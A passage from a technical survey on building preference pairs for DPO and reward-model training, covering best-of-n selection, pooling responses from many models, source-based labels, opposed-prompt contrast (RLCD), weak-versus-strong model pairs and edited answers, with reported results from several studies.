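Xiao and colleagues tested how extreme the selection of response pairs should be. They drew responses to UltraFeedback prompts at temperature 0.8, scored them with ArmoRM, and trained two Llama-3-8B models and two Mistral-7B models with DPO. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct when trained on the best and worst of n responses.

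| Responses drawn per prompt | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 23.8% |
| 2 | 31.9% |
| 5 | 45.2% |
| 20 | 46.9% |
| 60 | 43.0% |
| 400 | 42.0% |

Drawing five responses instead of two made a large difference, and the other three models also improved. But drawing hundreds made Llama-3-8B-Instruct worse than drawing five did, even though the gap in scores kept growing.

To find out why, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 responses per prompt and marked seven points in the distribution of their scores: the minimum, maximum, mean, and the points one and two standard deviations above and below the mean. They took the response nearest to each point and trained each of the four models on each of the 21 pairings, for 84 training runs. The best results generally came from pairing a preferred response at the maximum or two standard deviations above the mean with a rejected response two standard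 deviations below the mean. A smaller set of runs with 400 responses and Llama-3-8B-Instruct shows the pattern.

| Rejected response | Preferred: maximum | Preferred: 2 SD above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| 2 SD below the mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| 1 SD below | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| 1 SD above | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| 2 SD above | 28.4% | – |

Training on pairs of high-scoring responses gave poor results, presumably because the policy could learn little from such small differences. Pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses gave the lowest training loss but a mediocre model, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as overfitting. They argue that the extremes of a large sample are outliers, and that the loss flattens as the reward gap grows, leaving little to learn.

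The size of the gap cannot be the whole explanation. The DPO loss depends on the policy's own implicit margin, not on the reward model's scores. Also, in a normal distribution, the gap between the maximum and the point two standard deviations below the mean is the same size as the gap between the point two standard deviations above the mean and the minimum. Yet the first pairing gave 49.1% and the second 39.4%, so the damage came specifically from rejecting the minimum.

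A more likely reason is that the worst of 400 responses is a strange failure, such as a garbled answer or a needless refusal, or a response that ArmoRM badly misjudged. The policy can learn to avoid an error it makes once in 400 attempts without changing its usual answers. A response two standard deviations below the mean is still among the worst 2% or so, but it is probably more like the policy's ordinary mistakes.

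The exact position of the rejected response matters less than avoiding the minimum. With the maximum as the preferred response, rejecting the mean was less than a point worse than rejecting the response two standard deviations below the mean. Xiao and colleagues recommend rejecting the worst of five random responses and preferring the best of all n. They describe the worst of five as a substitute for the point two standard deviations below the mean, but under a normal distribution it is on average only 1.16 standard deviations below.

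With this rule, win rates mostly kept rising as n grew from 5 to 200. Its advantage over a baseline that uses far fewer responses is less certain. Xiao and colleagues cite another team's result of 48.2% for the same Llama model with ordinary best-against-worst pairs from five responses. Their own result with 400 responses was only slightly higher, at 49.1%.

### What a reward model learns from best-of-n pairs

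Selection also changes what a reward model learns, even if every label is correct. Pukdee and colleagues analyse the case where the preferred response is the best of n and the rejected one is an independent draw from the same policy. A reward model trained on unlimited data of this kind learns

reward(y) = log(P_best(y) / P(y)) + constant

where P(y) is the probability that the policy writes y and P_best(y) is the probability that y is the best of n draws. Let F(y) be the share of the policy's responses that are no better than y. If no single response is very likely, P_best(y) is about n · F(y)^(n−1) · P(y), and the learned reward becomes (n − 1) log F(y) plus a constant. When the rejected response is instead the worst of a separate set of n draws, the learned reward is (n − 1) log(F(y) / (1 − F(y))) plus a constant.

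| Responses compared | Rejected response | Learned margin, n = 2 | n = 5 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile and median | Random | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| 99th and 90th percentile | Random | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 90th percentile and median | Worst of n | 2.2 | 8.8 | 19.8 |
| 99th and 90th percentile | Worst of n | 2.4 | 9.6 | 21.6 |

The learned reward ranks responses correctly, and its margins grow roughly in proportion to n. But the margins depend on rank, not on how much the responses differ in quality. If a policy writes many almost equally good answers, two of them can be far apart in rank and so receive a large margin. Random rejected responses also teach the reward model little about the difference between good and excellent answers, as the second row shows. In practice, both responses come from the same set of n. No exact formula exists for this case, but Pukdee and colleagues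 prove that the learned margins approach the ones above as n grows.

Large margins make the order easier to learn from limited data, because small estimation errors no longer reverse it. But a large n also narrows the range of comparisons, because nearly every pair includes one of the policy's best responses. If the rejected response is the worst of n, nearly every pair also includes one of the policy's worst, while a random rejected response can be of any quality. Either way, the reward model is rarely trained on a comparison between two middling responses. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large n when labelled pairs are scarce and a small n when they are plentiful.

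Their experiments partly support this advice. On artificial data, n = 2 matched or beat larger values with at least 8,192 pairs, and with 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than n = 8. With responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, more data let small n match larger n but not beat it. There, 8,192 pairs at n = 2 gave the same accuracy as 2,048 pairs at n = 16 and needed half as many responses.

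The advice to use a large n is less convincing when people select the best response. Finding the best of n in a knockout tournament takes n − 1 comparisons, not the roughly log₂ n that Pukdee and colleagues give, which is the number of rounds. Choosing the best of 16 for 2,048 prompts would take 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times as many as labelling 8,192 ordinary pairs. A large n saves human effort only if people can spot the best response at a glance or a model selects it. Using a model reintroduces scoring errors, which the theory leaves out.

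The mix of candidates matters as well as their number. When Pukdee and colleagues made low-scoring responses more common among the candidates for safety prompts, the reward model became better at separating harmful responses from acceptable ones. Making high-scoring responses more common had the opposite effect. So a policy that rarely writes flawed but harmless answers may be a poor source of pairs for this purpose, however many responses the developer draws.

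### Comparing responses to different prompts

Best-against-worst selection needs a scorer before any pairs exist. The cross-prompt pairs that Sun and colleagues propose also widen the average gap, without needing one. The researchers tested this with simulated annotators, which they created by adding noise to the scores of a public reward model. For each of six language models, they trained new reward models on 40,000 pairs, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, and measured the quality of the response each reward model picked out of 500.

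Cross-prompt pairs gave better reward models than random pairs from the same prompt. The advantage was greatest when the same-prompt pairs were the two middle-ranked of ten responses. Training on those close pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model, while cross-prompt pairs worked well. When the same-prompt pairs were the best and worst of ten, crossing prompts made little difference. Crossing prompts and choosing the best and worst responses both seem to help by widening the gap between the responses the annotator compares.

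The simulation probably overstates the benefit of cross-prompt pairs, because the simulated annotators compared responses to different prompts as reliably as responses to the same prompt, and people are unlikely to do that. The extra gap also comes from some prompts scoring higher than others, regardless of which response the policy wrote. Developers cannot use these pairs in ordinary DPO, because the term log Z(x) cancels only when both responses answer the same prompt.

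## Pooling responses from many models

Developers can also widen the quality gap between two responses to a prompt by having different models write them. Many open preference datasets contain responses from a pool of models, often of very different strength. But responses from different models also differ in length, format and wording, and a policy may learn those differences instead of what makes one response better.

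### How developers build a pooled dataset

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, set the pattern for later datasets. They wanted to avoid comparing responses that were all alike, and worked in four steps:

1. They collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets.
2. They assembled 17 models, ranging from GPT-4 to the much weaker Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B, and picked four at random for each prompt.
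3. They gave each model a randomly chosen principle along with the prompt, such as an instruction to be honest, to make the responses more varied.
4. GPT-4 read the four responses together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

This produced about 256,000 scored responses, which developers can pair in several ways. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual rule is to label the highest-scoring response as preferred and a random one of the other three as rejected. Suppose that quality is normally distributed with a spread of 1 across the four responses and that the judge makes no mistakes. The average gap is then 1.37, compared with 1.13 for two random responses and 2.06 for the best and worst of the four. Near ties (gaps under 0.5, as before) make up 19% of pairs under the usual rule, 28%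 of random pairs and under 2% of best-against-worst pairs. The usual rule therefore gives more varied rejected responses than best-against-worst pairing, but also many more close comparisons. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that the preferred and rejected responses in UltraFeedback sometimes have the same score, which makes the label arbitrary.

*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an earlier family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes an updated version of this method. The developers replaced the older models in the pool, again drew four responses per prompt, and had GPT-4o rate them on the same four aspects. They preferred the response with the highest average rating and rejected a random one with a lower average, which rules out exact ties. They also added pairs they called on-policy, in the looser sense that the model about to be trained had written one of the two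 responses. Among prompts reused from supervised fine-tuning, 19,444 pairs were on-policy and 96,911 came entirely from other models. Including the model's own responses improved its average benchmark score.

The Tulu developers expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by using the other possible combinations of the same four responses to each prompt, but average performance stayed about the same. The choice of judge also mattered little, since models trained on labels from five different judges scored within 0.7 points of each other.

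Melikidze and colleagues built a larger pool of 30 open-weight models from 12 families. Judging all 30 responses to every prompt would be expensive, so a reward model first predicts the quality r of each response and the uncertainty u of that prediction. One of their methods, DeltaUCB, then picks the two responses A and B with the largest value of

(r(A) + c · u(A)) − (r(B) − c · u(B))

where c sets how much the uncertainty counts. This is the widest gap that the predictions make plausible. A language model judges that single pair, and the researchers retrain the reward model on the new labels before moving to the next batch of prompts. Melikidze and colleagues report that their datasets matched or beat earlier ones with as little as a sixth of the annotated data.

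### What a pool adds to the spread of quality

Suppose the quality of each model's responses to a prompt has a standard deviation of w, and the models' average quality varies with a standard deviation of b. The quality of a response from a randomly chosen model then has a variance of w² + b², so the difference in quality between responses from two such models has a variance of 2(w² + b²). With w, b and the annotator's error t all equal to 1, near ties make up 20% of pairs and the mislabel rate is 15%. For a single policy with the same w and t, the figures were 28% and 20%.

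The value of b depends on how unequal the models are, and the number of models has little effect. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores for a pool of 17 open models, as rated by a language model from 0 to 9. Fifteen of the averages lay between 6.1 and 7.1. The standard deviation of all 17 was 0.83, but it drops to 0.43 without the weakest model, Phi-3-mini, which averaged 3.6. Phi-3-mini therefore accounted for about three quarters of the variance between models. Despite the size of the pool, score margins of 0 and 1 were the most common.

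Replacing weak models with strong ones raises the average quality of a pool but can narrow the quality gaps between responses. This may be why *Olmo 3* found no gain from modernizing the judge and the models in an UltraFeedback-style pipeline, and found that widening the gap was critical. Outdated pools may be too weak for the model being trained. The Tulu developers' own mix of pairs beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for their 8-billion-parameter model and by 3.3 points for their 70-billion-parameter one. They suspect that most of UltraFeedback's responses came from models less capable than the larger model.

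Pairs drawn from a pool of models can also differ in mistakes and styles that rarely vary among one policy's responses. If a policy makes a certain mistake 99% of the time, only 2% of pairs sampled from it contain exactly one response with that mistake. Taking the second response from a model that makes the mistake half of the time raises that share to 50%.

### How the source can give away the label

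The differences between models that reduce near ties also make it possible to guess the better response without reading for quality. Under the same assumptions, someone who knew only which model had written each response, and which model was better on average, would pick the better response with probability

1 − arctan(w / b) / π

This is 65% when b is half of w, 75% when they are equal and 85% when b is twice w. The policy's input doesn't include which model wrote a response, but the style often reveals it. In the pool that He and colleagues used, for example, responses averaged 1,002 tokens from gemma-2-27b-it, 375 from gemma-2-9b-it and 261 from MiniCPM3-4B.

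To limit this problem, Cui and colleagues included models of several sizes from the same family, so that one style would appear in both good and bad responses. This weakens the link between style and quality but cannot remove it if one family is better overall.

In other datasets, who wrote a response is very strongly linked to whether it was preferred. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), experts wrote the preferred response in 91% of 5,386 pairs, while several models supplied rejected responses. A policy could fit about nine in ten of these labels by learning to tell the experts' writing from a language model's.

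Huang and Goyal trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on pairs of responses from Gemma-2-9B-IT and Mistral-7B-Instruct, with Gemma's response always labeled as preferred. Of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most in the trained model's answers, five were emoji tokens and most of the others produced bold text or bullet points. These kinds of token were also more common in Gemma's responses than in Mistral's. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 10.4% to 9.0%, although its length-corrected win rate rose slightly.

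A second experiment used human solutions to school mathematics problems as the preferred responses and the model's own solutions as the rejected ones. Accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%, and the trained model tended to produce repetitive sentences with meaningless calculations. Wrong labels are an unlikely cause, since the human solutions should have been reliable. The model seems to have learned that preferred answers contained more digits.

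### Measuring useful and incidental differences

Huang and Goyal propose a measure of how much of the difference between two responses is useful, which they call the distance-calibrated reward margin, or DCRM:

DCRM = (σ(m) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1)

Here m is the score margin, computed with the reward model ArmoRM. The edit distance e is the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one response into the other. The term p is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities that the reference model assigns to the two responses. DCRM is high when one response scores much better than the other but the two are otherwise alike.

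When m is small, the numerator is close to m/4, so DCRM is roughly proportional to the score margin divided by the total distance. This makes it easy to interpret, but two long responses usually have a larger edit distance than two short ones, so DCRM penalizes length even when the extra text is useful. DCRM also inherits the reward model's biases. If ArmoRM gives higher scores to responses with bullet points, DCRM will count a difference in bullet points as useful.

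The researchers compared several ways of making pairs from the same prompts. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval for two of the models they trained.

| Source of responses | How the pair was chosen | Average score margin (× 100) | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | – | 12.6% | 14.2% |
| Policy itself | Best and worst of five | 2.8 and 4.2 | 22.4% | 22.8% |
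| Gemma | Best and worst of five | 1.7 | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| Mistral | Best and worst of five | 2.1 | 15.5% | 19.4% |
| Gemma and Mistral | One from each, labelled by ArmoRM | 2.0 | 14.1% | 20.0% |
| Gemma and Mistral | One from each, Gemma always preferred | 1.0 | 13.3% | 17.8% |
| Gemma and Mistral | Widest score margin, from five each | 3.8 | 16.2% | 21.7% |
| Gemma and Mistral | Highest DCRM, from five each | 3.3 and 3.2 | 16.8% | 24.5% |

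(Their main table prints 10.3% instead of 17.8%, a figure that their complete results give for a different pair of models.)

ArmoRM scored Gemma's response higher in about 70% of the mixed pairs, so always labeling Gemma's response as preferred contradicted ArmoRM's scores in the remaining 30% and halved the average margin. This labeling gave the worst result for both models.

Huang and Goyal conclude that same-source pairs work better than pairs from different sources. The comparison is uneven because they selected each same-source pair from five responses but took only one response from each model for the basic mixed pairs. When they selected mixed pairs from five responses per model, LLaMA-2 did slightly better than it did with Gemma's or Mistral's responses alone, and LLaMA-3.2's performance fell between its results with those two sources. Mixing sources therefore hurts performance much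 less than the basic comparison suggests. LLaMA-2 still did far better with its own responses than with any other kind.

The results still support the idea that incidental differences matter. The mixed pairs with the widest score margins had about twice the margin of the Gemma or Mistral pairs, but trained the policy about equally well. Choosing pairs by DCRM gave narrower margins and better results for both models. It also raised the win rate of a third model, Gemma-2B, from 24.4% to 26.1%.

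Across their datasets, DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement in win rate, compared with 0.43 for the score margin alone and −0.51 for edit distance alone. More similar responses therefore tended to make better pairs, and DCRM predicted the improvement only slightly better than edit distance did. But similarity alone was not enough. When the researchers dropped the score margin and chose the most similar pairs of LLaMA-2's own responses, the win rate fell from 22.4% to 14.8%.

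### Pairing the policy's response with another model's

He and colleagues tested mixtures of on-policy and off-policy responses. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model and collected four of its responses to each prompt and four from other models. A language-model judge scored all eight. The researchers then formed four pairs per prompt, keeping the distribution of score margins the same in every condition.

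Pairs with one response from the policy and one from another model gave the best results, beating pairs drawn only from other models by an average of 1.4 points across the benchmarks and pairs of the policy's own responses by 2.6. The score margins matched, so the difference is probably not due to there being more close pairs among the policy's own responses. He and colleagues suggest that pairing the policy's current responses with those of another model keeps the comparisons both relevant and varied.

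The advantage depends on allowing the preferred response to come from either source. The researchers repeated the experiment with the preferred response always coming from the same source, pairing a high-scoring response from that source with a low-scoring one from the other. The averages below cover three benchmarks.

| Training pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 16.9 |
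| One own and one outside response, either preferred | 29.4 |
| Own response always preferred | 23.4 |
| Outside response always preferred | 15.9 |

Always rejecting the policy's own response left the policy slightly worse than no preference training. This may be because the policy could fit every label by making its own way of writing less likely, whatever the response said. Yan and colleagues' experiment with Baichuan2, described earlier, fits this explanation, since training on pairs that always ranked the dataset's solution above the policy's own hardly changed the models' results. Wrong labels are not a convincing explanation, because the judge had scored the preferred responses high and the rejected ones low.

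### Multi-model pairs in safety training

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the largest differences between sources when they trained models to refuse harmful requests. They used six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that had already had general and safety fine-tuning. They made preference pairs for the same 10,000 safety prompts in seven ways and trained each model on each set with DPO.

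The models then received 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark, and GPT-4o rated their answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. An attack counted as successful if the answer received a 5. The averages below cover the six models.

| Preferred and rejected responses | Average attack success | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen response from the dataset, policy's own | 57% | 31–69% |
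| Larger open model's, policy's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's, policy's own | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best and worst from the six models | 28% | 3–45% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best and worst from 11 models, including GPT-4o | 22% | 4–39% |
| Best and worst of the policy's own | 14% | 1–29% |

The source of the pairs made almost no difference on general tasks. With pairs made from general prompts, Llama-3.1-8B averaged between 56% and 58% on five multiple-choice benchmarks, and Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 63% with every kind of pair. These results don't support Wang and colleagues' description of multi-model data as helpful for these tasks. The benchmarks mainly test knowledge and reasoning that a model acquires before preference training, so they might not detect a change in the quality of its answers.

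To explain the safety results, the researchers compared pairs that combined GPT-4o's responses with the policy's own against pairs drawn only from the policy. With the mixed pairs, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate preferred from rejected responses almost perfectly. With the policy's own pairs, the loss fell slowly and the classifier's scores for preferred and rejected responses overlapped. Wang and colleagues conclude that the policy trained on mixed pairs learned superficial signs of which model wrote a response rather than how to recognise harm. Across all the datasets, models were safest when preferred and rejected responses were moderately easy to separate. When they were very hard to separate, the labels may have carried too weak a signal.

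The researchers could not identify which signs the policy used. For pairs of human-chosen and self-generated responses, attack success was 51% in this test. Equalizing average lengths changed it to 49%, removing stray formatting raised it to 60%, and matching the responses on relevance to the prompt gave 53%.

Another weakness of the three worst datasets was that their labels depended on the source of each response, and nobody checked them for each pair. The policies had already received safety training, so some of their rejected responses were probably sensible refusals. Training on those labels would teach a policy to refuse less, even if it never learned a superficial cue. The two pools partly avoided both problems, because a reward model chose the responses and any model could supply either response in a pair. This accounts for most of the gap between the worst and best results.

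The remaining advantage of the policy's own responses over the 11-model pool is less certain because it depends on the measure of attack success. Wang and colleagues also measured attack success by counting any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. On that measure, the attack success rate was lower for the 11-model pool (36%) than for the policy's own responses (54%). GPT-4o's ratings are probably more informative, since a response can be harmless without using a stock phrase.

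An earlier study shows that training on pairs from two models need not make a policy unsafe. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) collected responses to harmful prompts from two of Cohere's models and had GPT-4 choose between them. They fine-tuned a smaller model on the preferred responses and then applied DPO, mixing in general-purpose pairs. Harmful outputs fell by 54.7% compared with the original model. Fine-tuning alone reduced them by 56.6%, so the experiment does not show that DPO made the model safer. But DPO did not undo the gain from fine-tuning, perhaps because GPT-4 did not always prefer the same model's responses.

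### When the models resemble one another

Pooling can create contrast only if the models answer differently. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* with 100 open-ended queries, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They had 25 models each write 50 responses to every query at temperature 1.0, then compared numerical representations of the responses' meaning to measure how similar they were.

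Responses from different models to the same query had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Random responses to different queries scored only 0.1 to 0.2, although responses to the same query naturally share a subject. Responses from a single model were somewhat more alike, averaging above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Most of the metaphors about time called it a river or, less often, a weaver.

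Jiang and colleagues also looked at the 50 most similar responses to each query. These came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all have come from one if every model had its own distinct way of answering. Some models shared phrases word for word. Asked for a description of iPhone cases, both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o began with "Elevate your iPhone with our". The researchers could not establish the cause, but they mention shared training data and training on other models' outputs as possibilities.

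A developer who adds another model of this kind to a pool may therefore get little new content, at least for creative or open-ended prompts. The study excluded queries with one right answer, where a strong and a weak model could easily differ in correctness. Responses that share an idea, such as two metaphors about a river, can also differ in quality.

The researchers collected preferences from 25 annotators on each of 500 response pairs, with ten pairs for each of 50 queries. Annotators often disagreed, and on some pairs they were spread almost evenly across the possible answers. Collecting 25 labels per pair can reveal a small shared preference that a single label would miss. If each annotator has a 60% chance of picking the better response, the majority of 25 independent annotators picks it about 85% of the time. The labels are less useful for explaining why annotators disagree, because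 each annotator judged a pair only once.

Jiang and colleagues then compared the human judgments with scores from reward models and AI judges. The correlation was lower among pairs of similar quality, and also among pairs on which annotators disagreed. They attribute this to models being trained on clearer differences. But the correlation would fall on close pairs even if the scorer's errors were the same size on all pairs. A scorer whose random errors are as large as the real spread in quality has a correlation of 0.71 with true quality. If the spread is halved and the errors stay the same, the correlation drops to 0.45.

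## Pairs built to have a known better answer

Developers can produce pairs of responses in which one ought to be better, instead of sampling two responses and asking an annotator to choose. They might pair a strong model's answer with a weak model's, tell one model to answer well and then badly, or edit an answer to make it better or worse. Labeling these contrast pairs by how each response was produced costs almost nothing, but the label is wrong whenever the response that ought to be worse turns out better.

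### How accurate a label by source can be

Suppose that both sources produce responses with a spread of w and that their average qualities differ by m. The signed difference in quality, better source minus worse source, is then normal with mean m and variance 2w². In a pair with a quality gap of Δ, this difference is either +Δ, which makes the label right, or −Δ, which makes it wrong. Dividing the height of the normal curve at +Δ by its height at −Δ gives odds of e^(mΔ/w²), so

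P(label is right) = σ(mΔ / w²)

This is the logistic formula for annotator error, with s = w²/m. Labelling by source therefore makes most of its errors on near ties, as an annotator does, even though it ignores the responses' content. With w = 1 and m = 2, s is 0.5, close to that of the annotator in the earlier examples (about 0.55). To match an annotator with half that s, the sources' averages would have to be about 3.6 apart, so labelling by source is most attractive when annotators are inaccurate.

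The formula also implies a more serious error when the source that is better overall is worse on some kinds of prompt. On those prompts, m is negative, so more than half of the labels are wrong, and the pairs with the widest gaps have the least accurate labels.

### Opposed prompts to one model

Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, had one model write both responses under opposite instructions. Their method has four steps:

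1. The developer makes two copies of a conversation and adds a short description before the model's next reply, such as "harmless, helpful response" in one copy and "harmful, unhelpful response" in the other.
2. The model continues both copies.
3. The response to the positive description becomes the preferred one.
4. The developer trains a reward model on these pairs and uses it to train the policy by reinforcement learning.

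The usual alternative was to draw two responses to the same prompt and have a language model choose the better one. Yang and colleagues abandoned it because the two responses were often so similar in quality that label noise could overwhelm the training signal. In one example, a user wants to ruin someone's reputation, and both ordinary responses help. LLaMA-7B still gave one of them a 58% chance of being better, which was further from 50% than its probabilities for most pairs. When the responses came from opposed prompts, one advised against the plan and the other encouraged it. The researchers accept that close pairs would normally be valuable for training, but argue that it may be better to avoid them if nobody can label them accurately.

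The label is wrong when the model ignores or misreads the description. In one randomly selected example, a user asks how to vandalize a mailbox. Under the positive description, LLaMA-30B replied that there were many ways it could help, though it gave no specific advice. Under the negative one, it replied that the request was immoral. The label favours the first response, which is arguably worse.

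Yang and colleagues recommend writing prompts that push the model in opposite directions on the quality the developer cares about but are otherwise worded as similarly as possible, so that the responses differ little in other ways. They often found the similar wording more important, because training amplifies even small differences between the prompts. When they removed the contrast by using the positive description for both responses and having LLaMA-7B choose between them, GPT-4 judged the resulting policy less harmless than RLCD's in 81% of comparisons.

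### Whether contrast matters less as annotators improve

The researchers made training data with two sizes of LLaMA and used it to train LLaMA-7B. In the table, a separate reward model trained on human preferences determines whether a label is correct. The human scores come from raters who compared the final policies on 200 prompts. Each pair of scores adds up to 9, so 4.5 is a tie.

| Measure | 7B, opposed prompts | 7B, same prompt and AI label | 30B, opposed prompts | 30B, same prompt and AI label |
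|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, harmlessness | 54% | 44% | 60% | 46% |
| Correct labels, helpfulness | 68% | 56% | 74% | 66% |
| Human score, harmlessness | 5.62 | 3.38 | 4.71 | 4.29 |
| Human score, helpfulness | 5.88 | 3.12 | 4.51 | 4.49 |

With the larger model, the advantage of opposed prompts almost disappeared, probably because LLaMA-30B was a better judge. Yang and colleagues tested this by keeping the responses from opposed prompts but replacing the labels, which were based on the prompt that produced each response, with LLaMA's own judgments. GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the prompt-based labels in 86% of helpfulness comparisons at 7B, but in only 47% at 30B.

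The label accuracies fit this explanation only partly. On helpfulness, the lead of opposed prompts fell from 12 percentage points to 8, but on harmlessness it rose from 10 to 14, even as the lead in human scores shrank. The separate reward model may measure harmlessness poorly, since it rated LLaMA-30B's labels as less accurate than chance, yet the policy trained on them behaved reasonably well. Answer length may also have contributed to the smaller lead in human scores. On helpfulness prompts, the 7B version of RLCD produced answers averaging 118 tokens, compared with 35 for its rival. At 30B the averages were 108 and 85, so raters who preferred fuller answers had less reason to favour RLCD.

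Human labels also reduced the benefit of contrast. When human-labelled pairs made up a fifth of both 7B datasets, GPT-4 preferred RLCD on helpfulness in 56% of comparisons, down from 85%. Sharing a fifth of the data would itself make the two policies more alike, but the size of the drop suggests that accurate labels replaced much of the benefit of contrast.

Yang and colleagues therefore suggest weaker contrasts for larger models, though they did not test this. In their theoretical example, responses to each prompt have a spread of 1, and the prompts' averages are 3 apart. About 1% of pairs have a gap of 0.2 or less, compared with 11% when both responses come from the same prompt. A developer with a good annotator loses many useful close comparisons with such a strong contrast.

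### A stronger model against a weaker one

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, used model size to label pairs. They had Qwen 2.5 3B write the preferred response to each prompt in the Tülu 3 preference dataset, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B write the rejected one. They then used the pairs to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the supervised model from which Tülu 3's own preference training starts. The table shows averages over 11 benchmarks.

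| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Same Qwen pairs, labelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Original Tülu 3 dataset | 63.0 |

The 3B-over-1.5B pairs worked as well as the original data, which had relied on much larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgments. GPT-4o rated the preferred responses in the Tülu 3 dataset higher, at an average of 4.44 out of 5 compared with 3.98 for Qwen 3B's. Geng and colleagues conclude that a policy can learn from the difference between two responses even if neither is better than what it already writes. In a separate test, supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses from older, weaker models lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

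The size rule's labels matched GPT-4o's on 80.5% of the 3B-over-1.5B pairs. The size rule did not mislabel all the other pairs, because GPT-4o also makes mistakes. If GPT-4o were right 90% of the time and its errors were independent of the size rule's, the size rule would be right on 88% of the pairs. Replacing the size rule's labels with GPT-4o's did not improve the average score, so the disputed labels seem to have done little harm on these benchmarks.

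Under the normal model, labeling pairs by source gives the right answer 80.5% of the time when the two sources' averages are about 1.2 spreads apart. With w = 1 and t = 1, near ties would still make up 20% of pairs.

Geng and colleagues also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B, always labelling the larger model's response as preferred. They measured the average quality gap in each pairing by having GPT-4o score 10,000 responses from each model on a five-point scale. Wider gaps gave better results up to about 0.55 points, after which performance levelled off. The quality of the preferred responses mattered less, and improving them added little once they were about as good as the policy's own.

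Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the policy worse than it was without preference training. Geng and colleagues observed that DPO lowered the probability of both responses, and suggest that this is harmful when both are much better than the policy's own responses. Wrong labels are probably not the main cause. The size rule is likely to make more mistakes when two models are close in strength, but 32B over 14B did not make the policy worse, and those two models are probably closer than 72B and 14B.

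### Why two weak teachers can help a stronger student

Geng and colleagues prove that this can happen with a much simpler learner, a linear classifier that sorts points into two classes. Each classifier is defined by a vector in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that vector and the true classifier's. Two teachers label random points, and a student learns to prefer the stronger teacher's labels to the weaker one's.

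When the teachers agree on a point, the two parts of the update cancel. When they disagree, the student moves toward the stronger teacher's answer. On average, the student therefore moves in the direction

stronger teacher's arrow − weaker teacher's arrow

with both arrows scaled to length 1. The stronger teacher's arrow points more nearly in the true direction, so subtracting the weaker one leaves something that points partly toward the truth, however inaccurate both teachers are. The remainder comes from the teachers' mistakes. It is harmful if it reinforces the student's own mistakes, but in a space with many dimensions, mistakes chosen at random rarely line up. The theorem states that the student very probably improves if the useful part outweighs this harm and training stops in time.

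For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs would help in a space with more than 2,000 dimensions. But the improvement can be tiny. If all three make unrelated mistakes, stopping training at the best moment raises the student's accuracy to only about 80.2%, and training indefinitely would lower it to about 57%, worse than either teacher. The theorem explains how weak pairs can improve a student, but not why they raised Tülu's average score by six points. Language models trained on similar text may also share many mistakes, which would make harmful overlaps more common than the theorem assumes.

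### Use in Olmo 3 and later models

Olmo 3's developers adopted the method with a much wider gap between the two models, preferring Qwen3-32B's responses over Qwen3-0.6B's, the same pairing later used for Instella-MoE. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference data for the 7B Olmo 3 model without long reasoning included 125,000 of these pairs. Another 125,000 pairs came from a pool of 23 models with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and 10,000 more were multi-turn conversations. According to slides on the RLHF Book website, the developers also widened the gap in the judged pairs by deliberately including weak models in the pool and picking the worst response as the rejected one.

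*Olmo 3* reports that further supervised fine-tuning of the reasoning version on Qwen3-32B's responses lowered its score on every benchmark tested. DPO with the same responses as the preferred ones produced strong gains in mathematics and code, and a better starting point for later reinforcement learning than supervised fine-tuning alone. The developers' essay on the release, *Olmo 3*, notes that Hugging Face had used a very similar method for its SmolLM3 model.

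### Revised and degraded answers

A third way to build a contrast is to edit an existing answer. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 32,000 prompts and asked GPT-4-turbo to improve each answer while changing as little as possible. They labelled the revision preferred and the original rejected. They call the method CLAIR.

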